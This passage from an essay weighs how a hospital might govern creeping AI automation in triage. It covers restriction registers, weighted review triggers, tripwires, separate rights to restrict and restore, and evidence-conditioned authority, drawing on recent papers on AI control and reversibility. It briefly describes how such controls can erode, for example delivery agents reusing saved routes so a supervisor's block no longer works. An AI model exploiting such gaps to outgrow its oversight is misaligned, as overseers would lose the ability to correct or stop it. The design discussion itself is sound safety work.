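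*From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) proposes keeping a record of the ways an AI system is restricted. For each restriction, the record lists the effects blocked, the evidence that the restriction works, the assumptions behind it, and the events that should prompt a recheck. Developers would consult the record before an update and state which claims about control would no longer hold.

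An entry that combined the two might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the second check |
|---|---|
| At the last assessment | A second nurse checked every patient |
| Now | Software exempts patients with low scores |
| Approved by | Head of emergency nursing |
| Assumes | The first nurse reads the original notes |
| Recheck if | The summaries, the scoring model or the number of nurses changes |
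| Way back | Check everyone again, which takes one more nurse per shift |
| Last tried | A morning in March |

The "assumes" and "recheck if" lines matter most because they connect the staffing cut to a software change that another office made a year earlier. They can do this only if whoever wrote the entry thought of the connection.

Registers go out of date, as the gaps in federal AI inventories suggest. A hospital could make its register harder to ignore by having its records system reject orders from any software without a current entry. That would work for software that places orders itself, but not for a chatbot that a doctor consults on her phone.

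### Counting the seven changes

Suppose the hospital gives each change a severity from 1 to 3, for the harm that could follow if the software is wrong and nobody notices. It also rates how hard the change is to reverse: 1 if the hospital can undo it within a day, 2 if that takes weeks and 3 if it takes months. The weighted count since the last full assessment is then

C = Σ (points moved × severity × difficulty of reversal).

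A misleading summary gets a severity of 1 because the nurse still examines the patient. The next three changes get a 2 because a wrong urgency level can delay treatment. Removing the second check gets a 3, and an unnecessary blood test gets a 1. The staffing cut gets a 3 for severity. It also gets a 3 for reversal because rehiring takes months, while the hospital can undo the other six changes within a day.

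The last three columns in the table give the running total under three sets of weights. A total above 20 points triggers a review, after which the count restarts from zero.

| Change | Severity × reversal | Weighted points | Total with these weights | Total if changes 2–4 have severity 1 | Total for formal authority only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 × 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
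| 3 | 2 × 1 | 8 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 × 1 | 8 | 28: review | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 × 1 | 12 | 12 | 28: review | 20 |
| 6 | 1 × 1 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 24: review |
| 7 | 3 × 3 | 36 | 52: review | 40: review | 0 |

The hospital's original 5-point rule triggers three reviews but misses the staffing cut, which is the hardest change to undo. The weighted count triggers fewer reviews but catches the staffing cut. It gives only 4 points to the automatic ordering of tests, which would trigger a review under all five rules in the first table. Software that acts alone is easy to notice, but its mistakes in this case do little harm.

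The choice of weights can largely determine the result. A manager who argues that nurses will catch most bad scores can lower the severity of three changes from 2 to 1, which postpones the first review by a step. A manager who persuades the hospital to count only formal authority keeps the staffing cut from being counted. The hospital should therefore have someone outside the department that wants the change set the weights, before it knows which changes are coming.

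A more basic objection is that severity ratings, like levels of automation, are only ranks, so multiplying them is hard to justify. The trigger would depend less on arithmetic if any change the hospital couldn't undo within a month also got its own review, whatever the total.

The unit of counting matters as much as the weights. Suppose staff make five decisions about each of 100 patients, and software takes over one of the five for everybody. The software makes 20% of the decisions but affects all the patients. If the department later records ten decisions per patient, the same software's share falls to 10%. The hospital can avoid this problem by counting each type of decision separately and measuring how often the software made that decision in 100 similar cases.

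The hospital also has to remeasure the total at each review rather than add up its old estimates, because after the staffing cut each of the six earlier changes may account for more than the 4 points the hospital first recorded for it.

### Changes that belong to different offices

Counting points separately for each office would reproduce the original problem, because IT, the clinical committee and the finance department could each stay below 20 points. The count has to include every change that affects a given decision, whichever office makes it. One person, such as the head of emergency nursing, would be responsible for the way the hospital judges how urgently a patient needs care, and any office whose change affects that judgment would need her agreement.

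This arrangement is unfair to the office whose proposal triggers the review. With the first set of weights, IT, the clinical committee and the supplier use up 20 points without a review. The operations manager then proposes to sort the waiting list and has to wait for an assessment that mostly concerns other people's changes. Offices would learn to submit proposals early. The hospital can reduce that incentive by paying for reviews centrally, but it can't remove the delay. The head of nursing may also lack the seniority to stop the finance department, so she would need the right to take a dispute to the hospital's board.

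Tools can do things in combination that none can do alone. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-engineering system at the oil company ExxonMobil with four specialised AI agents, each able to complete a task that a person has defined. A supervising agent can take a request to "find and fix data gaps", have one agent locate the gaps and another diagnose them, and then start the repair. Zheng and colleagues rate each agent at the third of five capability levels and the combined system at the fourth. They recommend rating the combined system, and a hospital should assess its tools in combination too.

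### Tripwires and the calendar

Some proposals would widen an AI system's authority when people correct it less often. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes an agent that earns autonomy one skill at a time. The agent can move up a tier only if its correction rate is below a fixed limit and lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier, it passes a quality test (if a validated one exists), and a person authorises the move. If its performance deteriorates, the system moves it down automatically.

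Weber and Taneja recognise that a reviewer who has stopped checking would also make fewer corrections, so they recommend periodic seeded checks. In the hospital's trigger, the result of such a check can force a review even when every other number looks good. Weber and Taneja's small trial, with 40 to 60 prompts in each group, used another AI model to score the quality of the answers. It didn't test whether the rules for promotion work.

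Under Bara's framework, a team must immediately reduce an AI system's autonomy if too few people remain to check its output. This rule suits the emergency department particularly well because the staffing cut could trigger it without anyone calculating a percentage. Any team member can also demand the reduction without formal approval, while an increase takes at least three to eight work cycles, depending on the tier. With two-week cycles, an AI system would need at least 32 weeks to move from the lowest tier to the highest.

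When an error could have serious consequences, such as physical harm, Bara never allows an AI system above the second of the four tiers, in which a person reviews every output before use. If the hospital classified test orders as high-consequence, the sixth change would break the rule no matter how well the software had performed. A fixed cap is much simpler than a count and harder to weaken over time. But it would block a system that had become safer than the people reviewing it, and it wouldn't stop a reviewer from approving everything.

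Tripwires detect only what somebody chose to measure, so the rule also needs scheduled reviews. A starting point is the method plants use for corrosion inspections, which here means checking at half the time it would take to use up the allowance. The seven changes add 80 weighted points over about two years, or 3.3 a month. At that rate the 20-point allowance lasts six months, so a check is due every three. Without the staffing cut, the rate falls to 1.8 points a month and the interval grows to about five and a half months.

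A full assessment every three months would take too much of a busy department's time. A shorter check could take a day, as the workshop for creeping change does. Nurses would go through the register and say which entries no longer describe what they do.

Monthly software releases don't all need the same attention. Zheng and colleagues separate what a system *can* do from what it *may* do, so a more capable release doesn't automatically get more authority. The hospital would still have to test each release for new mistakes, but it would review the tool's authority only if someone wanted to raise the limit or a tripwire showed that staff had begun to rely on the tool more.

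### Who can stop it, and who can start it again

A triggered review needs a consequence, and a mild one is to suspend new automation until the review is finished. The existing tools keep running, so patients don't lose a system that works, and the hospital can still install security fixes or remove automation. The first set of weights would trigger two reviews in two years. If each took a month, the department would be unable to add automation for two months out of 24. The delay affects the people who want the next change, which gives them a reason to help finish the review.

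The review also needs a deadline for starting. Under the plant standard in the eCFR, an employer must begin investigating a serious near miss within 48 hours, and the team must include a contractor's employee if the contractor's work was involved. The hospital could adopt both requirements, with its software supplier treated as the contractor.

Han and Boyle propose separating the right to restrict a system from the right to restore it. Someone authorised in advance could impose a limited restriction at once and justify it afterwards, but lifting it would require new evidence and independent approval. They reason that stopping a system requires less evidence than restarting it. In the emergency department, a senior nurse could bring back the second check on a Saturday night, but the operations manager couldn't cancel it on Monday because the queue was long.

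That works well if the restricted state is safe. If bringing back the second check takes nurses away from very sick patients, the restriction causes harm too, and slow approval prolongs that harm. The hospital would have to decide in advance which restrictions a nurse can impose alone, and for how long.

### Authority that follows the evidence

Two other proposals would adjust authority continuously instead of waiting for a review. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, blends an AI recommendation with one from an independently validated process:

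action = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation.

The weight α runs from 0, where the organisation ignores the AI, to 1, where it follows the AI completely. If the AI recommends a 60-minute wait for a patient, the reference process recommends 20 minutes and α is 0.25, the patient waits 30 minutes. Bayesian updating, a standard way of revising beliefs as evidence arrives, raises or lowers the weight over time. The AI's stated confidence has almost no effect on the weight.

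Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones in simulated markets. It scored highest when the AI was unstable, improving or consistently good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly moved back towards the reference process scored slightly better. The scoring favours Dixon's policy because it measures the same objective that the policy is designed to maximise. On investment performance, the policy only tied on average rank with a rule based on the AI's stated confidence. Dixon also tested the policy on historical market data, but not in a working organisation.

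A blend suits an investment better than a patient, because a patient either gets a second check or doesn't. A hospital could instead use α as the share of patients it lets the tool handle. The reference process is a harder requirement, because the emergency department would need nurses who can still judge urgency without the software, and the seventh change removes some of those nurses.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes tying an agent's authority to the evidence that justifies it. A person sets an upper limit on that authority. Within the limit, the agent's authority shrinks when the evidence expires or no longer fits the circumstances, even if the agent itself hasn't changed. Suppose the hospital's evidence for the triage tool comes from a trial in which a second nurse checked every score. If the hospital then stops those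 checks, the evidence no longer applies and the tool automatically loses some of its permissions.

The design also covers pending actions. Each change in authority gets a new version number. If an agent requests an order under version 41 and the agent's limits tighten before the order goes out, the system rejects the order because the current version is 42. A hospital could use this to stop test orders that were waiting when a nurse restricted the software. Shajari tested the design in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker.

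Automatic adjustment would be much faster than a committee, but it responds only to connections that somebody has written down. It also lets authority rise again, up to the ceiling, without a new human decision. Weber and Taneja require a new authorisation for every increase, and Han and Boyle want independent approval. For a hospital, it seems safer to make reductions automatic and require human approval for increases, because a mistaken reduction usually causes delay, while a mistaken increase can injure someone.

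Of these proposals, only Zheng and colleagues' includes examples from a working institution. ExxonMobil keeps two deployed systems one level below what they could technically do. The data-engineering system could carry out whole repairs alone, but a person approves consequential actions because a bad repair can corrupt other data. The second system helps engineers with about 20,000 field reports a year and may only advise, because a wrong decision about equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

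That is evidence that a company can assign and use such limits. Zheng and colleagues give no error rates and don't compare the limits with higher or lower ones, so their work doesn't show that the limits prevent harm. The limit on advice also controls formal authority more than real authority, since a busy engineer may accept most of what the system tells her. Bara, and Han and Boyle, illustrate their proposals with invented examples and leave testing to future work.

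### Taking authority back

A review that finds too much automation is useful only if the hospital can act on the finding. Han and Boyle count a restriction as usable if it keeps the risk of a specified bad outcome at or below a ceiling, ε, while the system still delivers at least a minimum level of service, u. They consider a growing system reversible if at least one usable restriction exists at every step.

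In one example, AI agents plan deliveries, and a supervisor can close a region by refusing to issue routes into it. The agents later learn to save and reuse old routes. The supervisor can still withhold new routes, but doing so no longer stops deliveries to the region.

The emergency department would lose control in a different way. Suppose the hospital requires nurses to assess at least 90 of every 100 patients on time. With the tool turned off, they could assess 93 on time before the staffing cut, but only 70 after it. Managers could still turn the tool off, but the department would then miss the hospital's requirement, so no responsible manager would leave it off for long.

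Han and Boyle recommend installing and testing a new control before an old one stops working. For example, the hospital might replace the universal second check with a check on a random 20% of low-score patients, the starting rate Bara suggests for AI work that people check only by sampling. If 3,000 patients a month get low scores and 2% of them (60 patients) are sicker than their score suggests, the sample would include about 12 of the 60. That is enough to estimate how often the tool is wrong, but it doesn't replace the protection of the universal check, because the other 48 get no second look.

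Staff skills need similar care. Bara schedules regular work without AI for any task in which the AI does more than assist, so that people can still do the task and recognise a bad result. This practice is easy to cancel in a busy month, but recording in the register when staff last worked without the tool would at least make the cancellation visible.

Once the staff have left, a hospital can take authority back from the tool only slowly. If the department needs 20 nurses to work without the tool, has 14 left and can hire and train one a month, it will take six months to get there. Until then the hospital has to keep using software that it has reviewed and found unsafe, or send patients elsewhere. It may reasonably decide that the tool is so much better than the old process that it will never go back. In that case a named person should approve giving up the old process, and the hospital needs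 another check on the tool that doesn't depend on the nurses it no longer has.

Otherwise the staffing cut should come last. The hospital could keep the six posts for six months after the other changes, at a cost of 36 months of a nurse's pay, while it finds out how the tool performs. It could also take its first savings from overtime and contract labour, since extra shifts are much easier to bring back than experienced staff.
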